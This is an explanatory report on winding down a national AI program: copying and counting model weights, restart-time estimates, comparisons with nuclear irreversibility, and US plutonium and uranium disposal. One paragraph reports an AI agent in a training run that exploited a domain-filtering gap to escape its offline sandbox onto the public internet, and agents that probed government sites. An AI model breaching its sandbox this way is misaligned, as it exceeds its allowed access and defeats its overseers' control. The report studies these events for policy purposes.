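# Decommissioning the assets of a cancelled national AI program

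## What a cancelled AI program leaves behind

A national AI program is a government's effort to build advanced artificial intelligence for its country's purposes. The government may run the laboratories itself or direct private ones by giving them money, chips or a legal mandate. Such a program can end because a new cabinet cuts the budget, officials conclude that the work is too dangerous, or the country signs an agreement to stop. The trained models, computers and experts remain, and somebody has to decide what happens to them. Decommissioning is the planned work of bringing these assets to a defined final state. It is hardest for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because a frontier program's most valuable product is a file that an employee can copy in minutes.

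### National programs as of late 2026

Some governments build models themselves. The Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi government research body, makes the Falcon language models. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre trained a model called Apertus and released it in September 2025. South Korea instead picked five company-led teams in 2025 to compete at building a national model, and offered them chips and data. The United States mixes the two approaches in the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025. The Department of Energy is linking its laboratories' supercomputers and datasets to train models for science, with private firms as partners. None of these programs has produced a model of its own that rivals those of the leading American companies.

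The larger plans are still proposals. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year studying how the United States might carry out such a project and interviewed more than 100 specialists. They leave open whether the government should nationalise the private laboratories or contract with them, and they think it may need to start building a secure, gigawatt-scale data center within months. They also suggest that China's infrastructure spending, on the order of $250 billion after adjusting for prices, could be a first move towards a coordinated national strategy. Their chapters cover security, the chain of command, ownership and funding, but none covers closing the project down. The "offramp" they discuss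 is a way to spread the economic benefits to the public.

No government is known to have dismantled a program aimed at frontier AI. The closest recent events are companies that temporarily stopped training and small public AI projects that lost their funding.

### Pause, cancellation and decommissioning

A pause stops some or all of the work for a set time, or until the program meets some condition. The mandate, budget, staff and assets stay in place. Cancellation is the decision to end a program's mandate and funding, and it does not by itself dispose of the assets. A government can cancel a program and never decommission it, in which case owners, creditors and the staff's new employers determine where the assets go.

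Two American companies paused work on their most advanced models in the autumn of 2026. On September 20, an AI agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got onto the public internet. It was supposed to search an offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of domain names and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and, within days, paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was the company's second pause in three months. The company said it expected to need more pauses. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that it resumed reinforcement learning, the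 stage in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, on October 1. The restrictions limited what staff could do with the models and had no bearing on whether the company kept them.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a longer delay on November 30. It moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the chief executive giving two main purposes: better alignment and better security around the model weights. The delay was therefore meant to leave the company's most valuable asset safer and still in its hands. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that existing Claude models stayed available and that more than 100 technical employees moved to other projects, including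 alignment work. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. The delay is not the beginning of a shutdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable".

In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, a reader called Archimedes asked whether outsiders could tell such a delay from the ordinary gap between two training runs. The company might have just finished a round of pretraining and could use the time and chips for later stages of training. Another reader answered that an employee would probably expose a fake delay. A rival government would want stronger assurance than that before it believed a national program had stopped.

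### The assets

The central asset is the final weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them, along with suitable code and chips, can run the model. Checkpoints are copies of the weights saved during or after training, and engineers can resume training from them. The program also leaves training code, training data and records of both failed and successful experiments, which can save a successor from repeating the failures. Other assets include the chips, the buildings that house them and the contracts for electricity. The staff have tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and documents do not fully convey.

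A government's options for each of these assets depend on whether someone can copy it, whether it loses value over time, and whether an inspector could count it.

| Asset | Can someone copy it? | Does it lose value with time? | Can an inspector count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes, in minutes | Yes, as better models appear | Only the copies that the owner declares |
| Checkpoints | Yes, in minutes to hours | Yes, as better models appear | Only the copies that the owner declares |
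| Training code | Yes, almost at once | Slowly, as chips and methods change | No |
| Training data | Yes, in hours to days | Slowly | No |
| Experiment records | Yes, almost at once | Yes, as others publish the same findings | No |
| Chips | No | Yes, over a few years | Yes |
| Buildings and power contracts | No | Little, and they may gain value | Yes |
| Staff | No, but they can teach others | Yes, if they leave the field | The people, but not what they know |

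Model weights lose commercial value quickly because customers move to better models, but their capacity for harm can last longer. A model that is good at finding flaws in a piece of old software will keep finding them for as long as someone runs that software, even after much better models exist.

Chips also become outdated faster than buildings. Each new generation of chips does more work for the same electricity, so an older cluster soon becomes expensive to run for what it delivers. A finished site with a grid connection stays useful for longer. Harris and Harris put the lead times for essential infrastructure in years, so a country that gives up such a site may wait that long for another.

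Digital and physical assets differ most in how easily they can be counted. Chips carry serial numbers, fill large halls and draw a great deal of power. A weights file leaves no such trace, and even an honest owner may not know how many copies exist, since backups, test servers and engineers' working directories all hold them. Theft adds to the uncertainty. Insiders told Harris and Harris in an earlier investigation that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. The claim deserves some caution because it rests on unnamed sources with grievances about their employers' security, but one successful theft would put a copy beyond the reach of any closure plan. Abu Dhabi and Switzerland also can no longer recall the weights they have released for anyone to download.

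### How large a weights file is

The size of the file follows from two numbers:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter is one of the numbers a model learns. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 10¹² bytes, or one terabyte, and fits on a single portable drive. At eight bits per byte, the file is 8 × 10¹² bits. A link of 10 gigabits (10¹⁰ bits) per second would transfer it in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. Real links lose some capacity to overhead, which adds minutes rather than hours.

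Published models are close to the size the formula predicts. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, most of them stored at one byte, and the download is 1.03 terabytes. A later version, Kimi K2 Thinking, stores most of its parameters at half a byte. The formula gives 500 gigabytes for this version, but the actual size is 594 gigabytes because some parts of the model are stored at higher precision.

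Checkpoints from the middle of training are larger than the weights alone because they also include the running averages that the training algorithm uses to adjust the weights. In a common set-up, the total is about 14 bytes per parameter. A checkpoint for a trillion-parameter model is therefore 14 terabytes, which would take roughly three hours to copy over the same link. The training data for such a model may run to 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). At four bytes per token, that is 60 terabytes, which would take about 13 hours. A government would therefore have a slightly better chance of noticing staff taking the training data than of noticing them taking the weights.

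Anyone who has the file also needs hardware to run the model, but only a modest amount. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of recent years, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K2 needs at least 13 of them to hold its weights, and in practice two servers with eight chips each. Training takes far more hardware: the Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for almost two months to pretrain its V3 model, which has 671 billion parameters. A government that breaks up its large clusters but loses track of the weights therefore does very little to stop others from running the existing model, although it does make training a new one hard.

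### Three reasons for ending a program

What the final state ought to be depends on why the program is ending.

If a government cancels the program to save money, it wants to stop paying the large bills for electricity, salaries and leases, and to recover what it can. It therefore sells the chips or lends them to universities, and lets the staff go where they like. It has no reason to destroy the weights, because storing a one-terabyte file costs almost nothing and a company might buy it. A short restart time, the time the country would need to regain the capability, is an advantage in this case because the next government may want the program back.

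If officials end the program because they think the model is dangerous, selling the weights is the worst thing they could do. They need to make sure nobody can run the model, either by destroying every copy or by keeping the few that remain under guard. The chips can go to other work if only this model is dangerous. If officials fear the whole class of models, closure also has to cover the code, the records and the chips, since anyone with enough of these could train another, as well as the people who know how to use them. However, the government can do all this in private, because it doesn't have to prove to anyone else that the closure is complete.

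An agreement with rivals removes that privacy. The other side will want to see that the program is over. Because it cannot count copies of a file, it will press for limits on chips, buildings and power, which it can count, and for measures that would make a restart slow and hard to hide. The program might therefore end with a sealed cluster under foreign inspection, even if the model trained on it was harmless. Deleting the weights would also matter, but a deletion that no outsider can confirm builds little trust.

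These final states conflict. Selling the chips to the highest bidder makes sense if the aim is to save money, but it could wreck an agreement if the buyer is an ally with its own AI program. Wiping every disk on the day of cancellation might be prudent for a dangerous model, but it could also destroy the records inspectors would need to establish how many copies existed. A government that cancelled for more than one reason has to decide which reason takes priority for each asset before anything is moved.

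### Two small cancellations

In August 2024 Britain's new Labour government withdrew £1.3 billion that its Conservative predecessor had promised for computing, as ITPro's *£1.3 billion in funding for AI and tech projects scrapped by government* reports. Officials cited billions of pounds of unfunded commitments. Of the £1.3 billion, £500 million was for the AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power for AI. Most of the rest was for an exascale supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, a machine able to do a billion billion calculations per second.

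There was little to decommission because the supercomputer was still a plan, although the university had begun developing the site and had spent £31 million on the project. ITPro reports that about £300 million already committed to the AI Research Resource went ahead, so the cut affected promised funding and not existing equipment. The university's computing centre also kept its specialists employed because it was running the existing national supercomputer. With the site and team in place, the project mainly lacked money. In January 2025 the same government promised to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030, and that June, ten months after the cancellation, it put up to £750 million into a new national supercomputer at Edinburgh.

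The American case was smaller and went worse for the people in it. AI2ES, a research institute led by the University of Oklahoma, applied AI to weather, climate and coastal oceanography. Seven universities took part, and the National Science Foundation had paid about $20 million over five years. In June 2025 the foundation emailed the institute's director, Amy McGovern, to say that the grant would not continue. Riddle reports in *The federal government ends funding for an ambitious AI project* that the institute had expected another $20 million over the next five years. It had a year to spend what was left of the original grant.

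The reason for the cancellation was disputed. The White House budget office told Riddle that the program had put "climate change hysteria" into AI models, while a former foundation employee guessed that the agency was preparing for a smaller budget. FedScoop's *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding* reports that the foundation gave no specific reason and said further awards remained possible. Neither account mentions any instruction about what to do with the institute's models, code or data. One of the models predicts when cold water will stun sea turtles off Corpus Christi, so that the authorities can close the bay to boats, and there was no safety reason to restrict access to it.

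The institute lost people and the links between them. McGovern told FedScoop that the decision "destroys AI2ES" because smaller grants to one or two researchers cannot keep seven universities working together. The grant had supported about 50 students at Texas A&M University's Corpus Christi campus alone. Alan Gerard, a former director at the government's severe storms laboratory, told Riddle he doubted that another group could take up the work quickly. McGovern had an obvious interest in the grant, but Gerard was not involved in the project. If he is right, the institute may take years to rebuild, even though anyone could quickly copy its software.

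## How long a restart would take, and how irreversible an ending can be

A government that closes a dangerous program wants to make a restart difficult, which was not the aim of the British government or the American science agency when they withdrew their money. A rival that has agreed to close its own program wants the same thing, and both need a way to judge how long a restart would take. Specialists in nuclear disarmament have worked on this problem since the 1990s, and they call the property they are looking for irreversibility.

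### The nuclear scale

In 2000 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed that a "principle of irreversibility" should apply to disarmament, but they did not define it. Disarmament cannot be irreversible in the dictionary sense, because a country that has built nuclear weapons once can build them again if it is willing to pay. *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2011) therefore defines irreversibility as the cost and difficulty of reversing disarmament, and divides it into a scale of five levels. A country at any level has also taken all the measures in the rows above it.

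| Level | What the country does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Takes its warheads apart and stops making fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can explode) for weapons |
| 2 | Destroys the pits, the metal cores of the warheads |
| 3 | Destroys its stocks of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, and lets inspectors monitor all its nuclear facilities |
| 4 | Eliminates the plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel |
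| 5 | Gives up every nuclear facility, including power reactors |

Fissile material appears at every level of the scale because it is the hardest ingredient to obtain. Cliff and colleagues warn, however, that the effect of any measure depends on what the country still has. Closing an enrichment plant achieves little if the country keeps a large stock of enriched uranium, and a country with finished pits in storage can do without a pit factory. They also distinguish irreversibility from verification. Inspectors can report that a country is rearming, and the prospect of a report may deter it from trying, but they cannot stop it.

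*The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein, 2025) estimates how long a country would need to produce ten or more nuclear weapons after different disarmament steps. A country that has destroyed its pits but still has a working pit factory would need months to a year. Without the factory, it would need several years. Converting the fissile material into a form unfit for weapons adds at least two to five years. Eliminating all enrichment and reprocessing plants, including civilian ones, adds five to ten years or perhaps longer. The estimates are the technical judgement of Adam Bernstein, who spent his career at two American weapons laboratories, and there are few historical cases to check them against.

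A long restart time helps only if somebody notices the restart, so Mayhew and colleagues consider how easily a country could hide each kind of work. A rival may worry less about a restart that needs two years of visible construction than about one that needs six months of work hidden in a basement.

The measures that would inspire the most confidence are also the hardest to get governments to accept. Eliminating every enrichment plant would be the most reliable of these, and inspectors could check it fairly easily at known sites, since confirming that a plant is gone is simpler than monitoring its use. But countries that depend on nuclear power would have to replace their electricity supply, and Mayhew and colleagues expect them to refuse. More intrusive inspections would also give the other side more assurance but make it less likely that anyone will sign.

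All these estimates concern what a country is able to do. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, separates this capacity, meaning the materials, expertise and infrastructure needed to rearm, from the political intent to do so. A weapons complex survives only as long as a government keeps funding it, training recruits and persuading politicians that it is worth having. Once that effort stops, the complex gradually deteriorates, and the country may stop thinking of itself as one that needs such weapons. Intent needs separate attention because, as the Edinburgh case shows, the same government can change its mind within a year, with no change of party and no new threat.

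Ritchie also draws on a 2018 paper from the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which distinguishes adequate irreversibility from total irreversibility. Governments can work towards an adequate level step by step. Nobody can guarantee that a country will never rearm, but Ritchie thinks total irreversibility is still useful as what Kant called a regulative ideal, a standard people can approach without ever reaching.

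### The case for keeping a way back

Christopher Ford, a former American assistant secretary of state who worked on nonproliferation, objects to both the term "irreversibility" and the goal. In *Critiquing the "Irreversibility" of Nuclear Disarmament*, Ford (2024) calls strict irreversibility a fiction, since anyone who built a weapon from scratch could do it again more easily, and sees no sense in demanding the impossible. This is a fair criticism of diplomatic documents that call for irreversibility without saying how much. It does little to weaken the arguments of Cliff and colleagues or Ritchie, who also accept that weapons can be rebuilt and treat irreversibility as a matter of degree.

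Ford's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a government may disarm further and faster if it knows it can reverse the decision. After the Cold War the United States took thousands of warheads out of service but kept some intact in storage in case relations with Russia worsened. Ford argues that without this reserve the country would have cut its deployed arsenal much more slowly. The United States also let its weapons factories shrink until they could do little more than maintain the existing arsenal, and Ford suspects that this has encouraged Russia and China to build up their own arsenals. The argument about the reserve fits what American officials said at the time, but Ford is guessing at Russian and Chinese motives and offers no evidence from either country.

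The same difficulty arises when governments negotiate. Mayhew and colleagues take the term "irreversibility paradox" from Joseph Rodgers and Heather Williams, who observe that states worried about their security want flexibility in any agreement they sign. A withdrawal clause makes an agreement easier to undo, but fewer states would join without one.

In the 1980s the writer Jonathan Schell went further and proposed that a disarmed world should rely on the ability to rearm. Under this "weaponless deterrence", each former nuclear power would keep the staff, factories and materials to rebuild its arsenal quickly, so a country that cheated would gain only a short lead. Cliff and colleagues set out several objections. The US National Academy of Sciences pointed out that permitted weapons work would provide cover for forbidden work, and that in a crisis countries poised to rearm might race each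 other to do so. James Acton and George Perkovich doubted that governments could keep skilled people on standby for long. They added that a rival could bomb the factories, because inspectors would already have revealed their locations. Ford, too, thinks the scheme is probably unworkable. The more modest claim that some reversibility is useful in some circumstances remains, but Ford does not say how to identify those circumstances.

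An agreement between two countries to close their AI programs is more likely to hold if both would need about the same time to restart. If one deletes its weights and the other secretly keeps a copy, the cheat can run its model again within hours, while the honest party has to train a new one. Fear of ending up in that position gives each side a reason to hide a copy. If both could be sure that the other needed five months, neither would gain much by moving first, and each would have time to respond. Cliff and colleagues similarly argue that, for nuclear weapons, being able to predict how long a rival would take to rebuild may matter more than any other benefit of irreversibility.

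### A scale for AI programs

A comparable scale for AI starts with a program that has only stopped work and ends with one that has lost its weights, chips and staff. The times below are rough estimates for a frontier program with about 100,000 chips. As in the nuclear table, each row adds to the ones above it.

| What the government has done | What a restart requires | Restart time |
|---|---|---|
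| Stopped work and kept everything | An order to resume | Hours to run the model, days to resume training |
| Deleted all weights and checkpoints | A new training run | About five months, plus later training stages |
| Deleted the code, training data and experiment records | New software and data, then a training run | Perhaps a year |
| Destroyed the chips | A new cluster as well | One to two years, or less if it can rent chips |
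| Dispersed the staff | A new team as well | Two years or more |
| Joined other countries in dismantling chip production | New chip factories as well | A decade or more |

OpenAI's autumn pause belongs in the top row, since the model and chips were ready throughout. The equivalent in nuclear disarmament is taking warheads off their missiles and storing them nearby, which Cliff and colleagues think a country could reverse in hours or days.

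Deleting the weights is the first step that makes a restart much slower, but only if every copy is deleted. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes proving this to another state as an unsolved problem. A suspicious rival would therefore plan for a restart within hours, even if one would really take five months. Breaking up the cluster would not reassure the rival, because a few chips are enough to run a hidden copy.

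The estimated delay from destroying the chips varies most from country to country. Mayhew and colleagues put the delay from closing military enrichment and plutonium plants at about five years, or less where a country has a large civilian nuclear industry. Commercial data centres likewise shorten the delay for an AI program. The United States could rent or requisition another cluster, whereas a country whose only large cluster belonged to the program would have to queue for new chips. To reach the equivalent of level 5, a country would have to give up its commercial data centres too, and it would be at least as reluctant to do that as countries are to close their nuclear power stations.

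There is little evidence on how long a new team would take. The Manhattan Project produced the first nuclear weapons in about four years, with almost no existing infrastructure. In AI, the closest example is xAI, which was founded in 2023 and had a model near the frontier within two years. It had a great deal of money and could hire experienced people and buy chips on the open market. A government trying to restart a program in breach of an agreement would have more trouble hiring those people and buying chips.

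The decade in the bottom row comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The team, which includes Barnett, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. They estimate that if governments decommissioned both the existing chips and the industry that makes them, rebuilding what a country needed might take a decade or more. Their proposed treaty doesn't include this step. It would put large clusters under inspection and let people keep using existing AI models, because they think governments are more likely to accept that. They acknowledge that this would allow a faster restart.

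A program can go through the rows out of order. The weather institute in Oklahoma kept its files but lost its staff. A government could do the opposite, deleting every file but keeping the team employed. It could then start a new training run as soon as the team had rebuilt the software and data.

### How long retraining takes

The five-month figure for retraining comes from a short calculation:

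time in seconds = training compute ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run. Utilisation is the share of the chips' rated speed that the run achieves after delays such as waiting for data from other chips. A deleted model might have taken 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, which is in the range of the largest training runs of 2025. If the program still has 100,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ operations per second (about the speed of an H100), and achieves 40% utilisation, the cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second. At that rate, repeating the training run would take 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days.

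The formula's result is close to the length of a real training run. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. With 2,048 chips and the same assumptions about speed and utilisation, the formula gives 57 days. DeepSeek took almost two months to pretrain V3, the model it turned into R1, on the same number of chips.

Developers have moved on to larger runs since 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. One more year at that rate brings the figure to 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations. The next table shows how this and some other changes to the inputs affect the retraining time. Its newer chip is Nvidia's B200, rated at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and utilisation stays at 40%.

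| Case | Training compute | Chips | Retraining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 × 10²⁶ | 100,000 H100s | 145 days |
| The program keeps a tenth of its chips | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10,000 H100s | Almost 4 years |
| Newer model, old cluster | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 100,000 H100s | Almost 2 years |
| Newer model, newer and larger cluster | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 200,000 B200s | 161 days |
| A model like DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 100,000 H100s | 28 hours |

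The newer model takes about as long to retrain as the original example if the cluster has grown with it, probably because developers tend to choose a model size that their cluster can train in some months. They have little reason to plan a run of several years, since better chips and methods would overtake it. As long as the cluster survives, retraining the program's best model will probably take months, whatever the year. Deleting smaller models achieves very little, because a large cluster can replace one in a day or two.

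The formula covers one successful run of pretraining, the main training stage, so the true time is usually longer. It leaves out collecting and cleaning the data, which could take months if the government deleted the data too. It also omits the small experiments that engineers use to choose settings, any failed runs, and the reinforcement learning and safety testing that follow pretraining. Utilisation is also uncertain, and at 30% the original estimate of 145 days rises to 193.

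A restart could be faster than the formula's estimate. Engineers who have trained the model before, or who still have the records, can skip most of the experiments. They may also settle for a somewhat weaker model that takes far fewer operations to train, and they can use methods developed since the original training run.

### How better methods shorten the time

Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of performance with less computing. If the compute required falls by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years

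retraining time = original time ÷ *g*ᵗ

Scher and colleagues use a 2024 study's estimate that training efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a program that could retrain its model in 145 days when it closed would need 48 days a year later and 16 days the year after that, even if its chips stayed the same and its staff did no work in the meantime.

Estimates of the yearly gain differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold, taken from a 2024 study, and Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

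| Yearly gain | Retraining time after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 72 days | 36 days |
| 3 times | 48 days | 16 days |
| 6 times | 24 days | 4 days |
| 60 times | 2.4 days | About an hour |

The bottom row shows why the highest estimates should not be extended very far. An hour of work on 100,000 chips will not replace a model that originally took five months.

One of the newer estimates is the work of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single score for each model. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family the training method stays the same while the amount of compute varies, so the differences in score show how much compute alone contributes. The relation they assume is

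score = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit from extra compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. The average *k* across the three families was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for the same performance therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

That central figure is twice the one in the MIRI proposal, but it is very uncertain. Estimates across the three families range from no gain to fiftyfold. The Llama 3.1 family alone implies a gain of about twentyfold, which Ho and colleagues find suspicious but cannot explain. Sixfold is no more than a reasonable middle value, since it is based on only three families.

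A flat yearly rate may also be the wrong way to describe the gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the estimated improvement between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: replacing the LSTM, an older type of neural network, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and finding a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so a restarted program with a full-size cluster would gain more from changes of this kind than one with a few hundred salvaged chips. Any recent program will already have adopted both changes, so its future savings depend on new discoveries.

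Even moderate algorithmic progress would have serious consequences for a lasting closure. Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. If the compute required fell threefold each year, a training run that now needs 100,000 chips could be done in the same time with only 16 after eight years. At sixfold, the same reduction would take less than five years. The calculation leaves out memory limits, and small clusters may gain less than the average, but it explains why the MIRI treaty would restrict research into better training methods as well as chips. Chips that have spread to many owners are difficult to recover, but Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can withdraw a method once others know it.

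The basic science behind nuclear programs is decades old, and restarting one becomes slower as machinists and designers retire without successors. An AI program also loses tacit knowledge when its staff leave, but companies and universities abroad keep publishing methods that a later program could use. It is not clear which effect is larger. If methods improved threefold a year, a government would have to remove two-thirds of the remaining chips every year to keep the retraining time at 145 days.

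### When others have the capability too

Destroying a program's assets can keep a capability out of the world only until someone else develops it. The delay is the program's restart time or the time its nearest rival needs to catch up, whichever is shorter. If a rival releases its weights, the delay ends for everyone, including the government that closed the program, because anyone can download the new model.

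The 2025 evidence allows two estimates of the gap. Scher and colleagues thought that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Scores calculated by Ho and colleagues suggest a similar figure. The ten best models of late 2025, which came from several companies, were within about 0.2 points of each other, and the leading score was rising by 0.55 points a year. At that rate, a gain of 0.2 points takes a little over four months.

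Neither figure directly measures how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind. The Chinese estimate is probably close, since DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have released the weights of their leading models. But the gap changes with every major release, and overall test scores can hide large differences in a particular skill. A government deciding whether to destroy a model because it is good at, say, finding software flaws would need to test the available rivals on that skill.

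If a national program is six months ahead of foreign companies, a government that closes it while others continue gains little by destroying the chips. Deleting the weights already sets the program back by about five months, and a foreign company may have an equivalent model a month later. The remaining reason to destroy the chips is to prevent the program from training a better model. If officials closed the program because its model was dangerous, the most valuable use of those six months may be to prepare for someone else to have a similar one.

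Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China both stopped under an agreement, the next country would need a couple of years to catch up. The five months needed for retraining would then limit the delay, and giving up chips could add a year or more.

People could still use most existing national programs' models if the originals were destroyed, because models such as Falcon and Apertus are already public. A specialised model could be an exception. If the Genesis Mission trained a model on data that only the Department of Energy holds, there might be no outside equivalent for years, even if the model were far behind the frontier in everything else.

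## How nuclear weapons have been dismantled

Specialists base their estimates of how long nuclear programs would take to restart partly on experience. The United States and Russia have dismantled tens of thousands of warheads since the 1980s, and South Africa gave up a complete arsenal. In each case, dismantling the weapons took much less time than settling what would happen to the material inside them.

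### Taking a warhead apart

A modern American warhead has two stages. The first contains a plutonium shell called the pit and a layer of chemical explosive that crushes the pit to start the nuclear reaction. The second contains uranium and fusion fuel and produces most of the energy.

Dismantlement starts when the military retires a weapon. Crews take it off its missile or out of its bomber base, remove parts that need regular replacement, such as the bottle of tritium gas, and put it in guarded storage. At this point the military could still return it to service. Armed federal agents then drive it to the Pantex plant near Amarillo, Texas, where the United States assembles and dismantles all its warheads.

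Technicians at Pantex X-ray the weapon to check its condition, remove the casing and electronics, and separate the two stages. The most dangerous step is separating the explosive from the plutonium pit, which they do in round concrete rooms with tonnes of gravel overhead. If the explosive went off, the roof would fall in and the gravel would trap the plutonium. Workers then burn the explosive, crush or shred the sensitive parts, and send the second stage to a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They seal the pit in a steel container and store it at Pantex.

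The Pantex plant dismantled more than 1,000 warheads a year in the early 1990s. It dismantled 12,088 between 1994 and 2023, but only 69 in 2023, when about 2,000 retired warheads were still waiting. Most of the delay comes before work on a warhead begins, because Pantex also maintains the weapons that remain in service, and engineers have to work out safe procedures for each type before anyone opens one. The military retired the B53, a very large bomb from the 1960s, in 1997, and Pantex took the last one apart in 2011.

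Plutonium takes longer to dispose of because no chemical process destroys it, and its main isotope has a half-life of about 24,000 years. A government can split the atoms in a reactor, or mix the plutonium with something that makes it hard to recover and bury it. Either method needs specialised plants, safety licences and a site that will accept the resulting material. Until the plutonium is disposed of, the warhead cores, called pits, remain in storage, ready for use in new warheads.

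### Surplus plutonium in the United States

The American government does not publish the number of plutonium pits at Pantex. Outside estimates are around 15,000, and the plant's limit is 20,000. Some of the pits are a reserve for future weapons, and the rest are surplus. The government last reported its total plutonium surplus in 2012, when it was over 60 tonnes, according to CSIS's *Pitting Nuclear Modernization Against Powering AI*.

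In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium. Mayhew and colleagues trace the methods in the agreement to a 1994 proposal by the US National Academy of Sciences to make the plutonium about as hard to recover as the plutonium in used power-station fuel. One method was to blend it with uranium into mixed-oxide fuel and burn it in reactors. In 2007 the United States started building a factory for this fuel at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The estimated cost rose from about $5 billion to $17 billion, and the Department of Energy cancelled the factory in 2018 after spending around $5 billion.

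The replacement plan was to dilute the plutonium with a powder that is hard to separate from it and bury the mixture in a salt formation in New Mexico. The US Department of Energy authorised this in 2016 and sent the first material in 2022, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *US Department of Energy makes plutonium available to industry* (2025). The new plan was cheaper, but Russia objected. Burning plutonium in a reactor changes its mix of isotopes, but dilution does not, so a determined government could dig the material up and purify it. S&P Global reports that President Putin suspended the agreement in October 2016 after rejecting the burial plan. Russia formally withdrew in October 2025.

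American policy changed again on May 23, 2025, when President Trump ordered the department to stop diluting plutonium and offer it as fuel for new types of reactor. ExchangeMonitor's *Executive order halts surplus plutonium disposal; exempts South Carolina* (2025) notes that the order exempts the department's legal obligations to South Carolina. A 2020 settlement requires the department to remove 9.5 tonnes of plutonium from the state by 2037.

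The Department of Energy has since offered companies 19.7 tonnes of plutonium. About 7.1 tonnes of it is weapons-grade, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, although campaigners describe all of it that way. The rest could still be used in a bomb, but less conveniently. The department has been negotiating with five companies since May 27, 2026, and expects them to pay for the processing plants (Department of Energy, 2026). Plumer (2026), in *U.S. Seeks to Give Weapons-Grade Plutonium to Start-Ups for Fuel*, reports that private American companies have never had access to weapons-grade plutonium. Kovac (2026), in *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons*, notes that the country has no mixed-oxide reactors to burn it in. In September, environmental groups sent the department a legal demand for a public review, according to nuclear-news'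 *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway* (2026).

The department may still send some of the 19.7 tonnes back for burial. Since 2007 the government has pursued three different final states for its surplus plutonium, most of which remains in storage.

### Russian uranium in American power stations

Weapons uranium is easier to deal with than plutonium because it can be diluted. A bomb needs uranium that is mostly uranium-235, usually around 90%, while a typical power station uses fuel with less than 5%. Blending in uranium that is nearly all uranium-238 makes the material useless for a bomb, and no chemical process can separate the two isotopes again. Plutonium can't be diluted this way because it has no harmless isotope available in useful quantities.

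In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium after Russia had diluted it. The amount of fuel from each tonne follows from the share of uranium-235 before and after:

tonnes of fuel per tonne of weapons uranium = (*w* − *b*) ÷ (*f* − *b*)

Here *w* is the share of uranium-235 in the weapons uranium, *b* the share in the material blended with it and *f* the share in the finished fuel. With typical values of 90%, 1.5% and 4.4%, each tonne of weapons uranium makes about 30 tonnes of fuel, and 500 tonnes make about 15,300. Russia had delivered around 14,400 tonnes of fuel by the end of 2013. The weapons uranium was equivalent to about 20,000 warheads, and for much of the delivery period the fuel generated about a tenth of American electricity.

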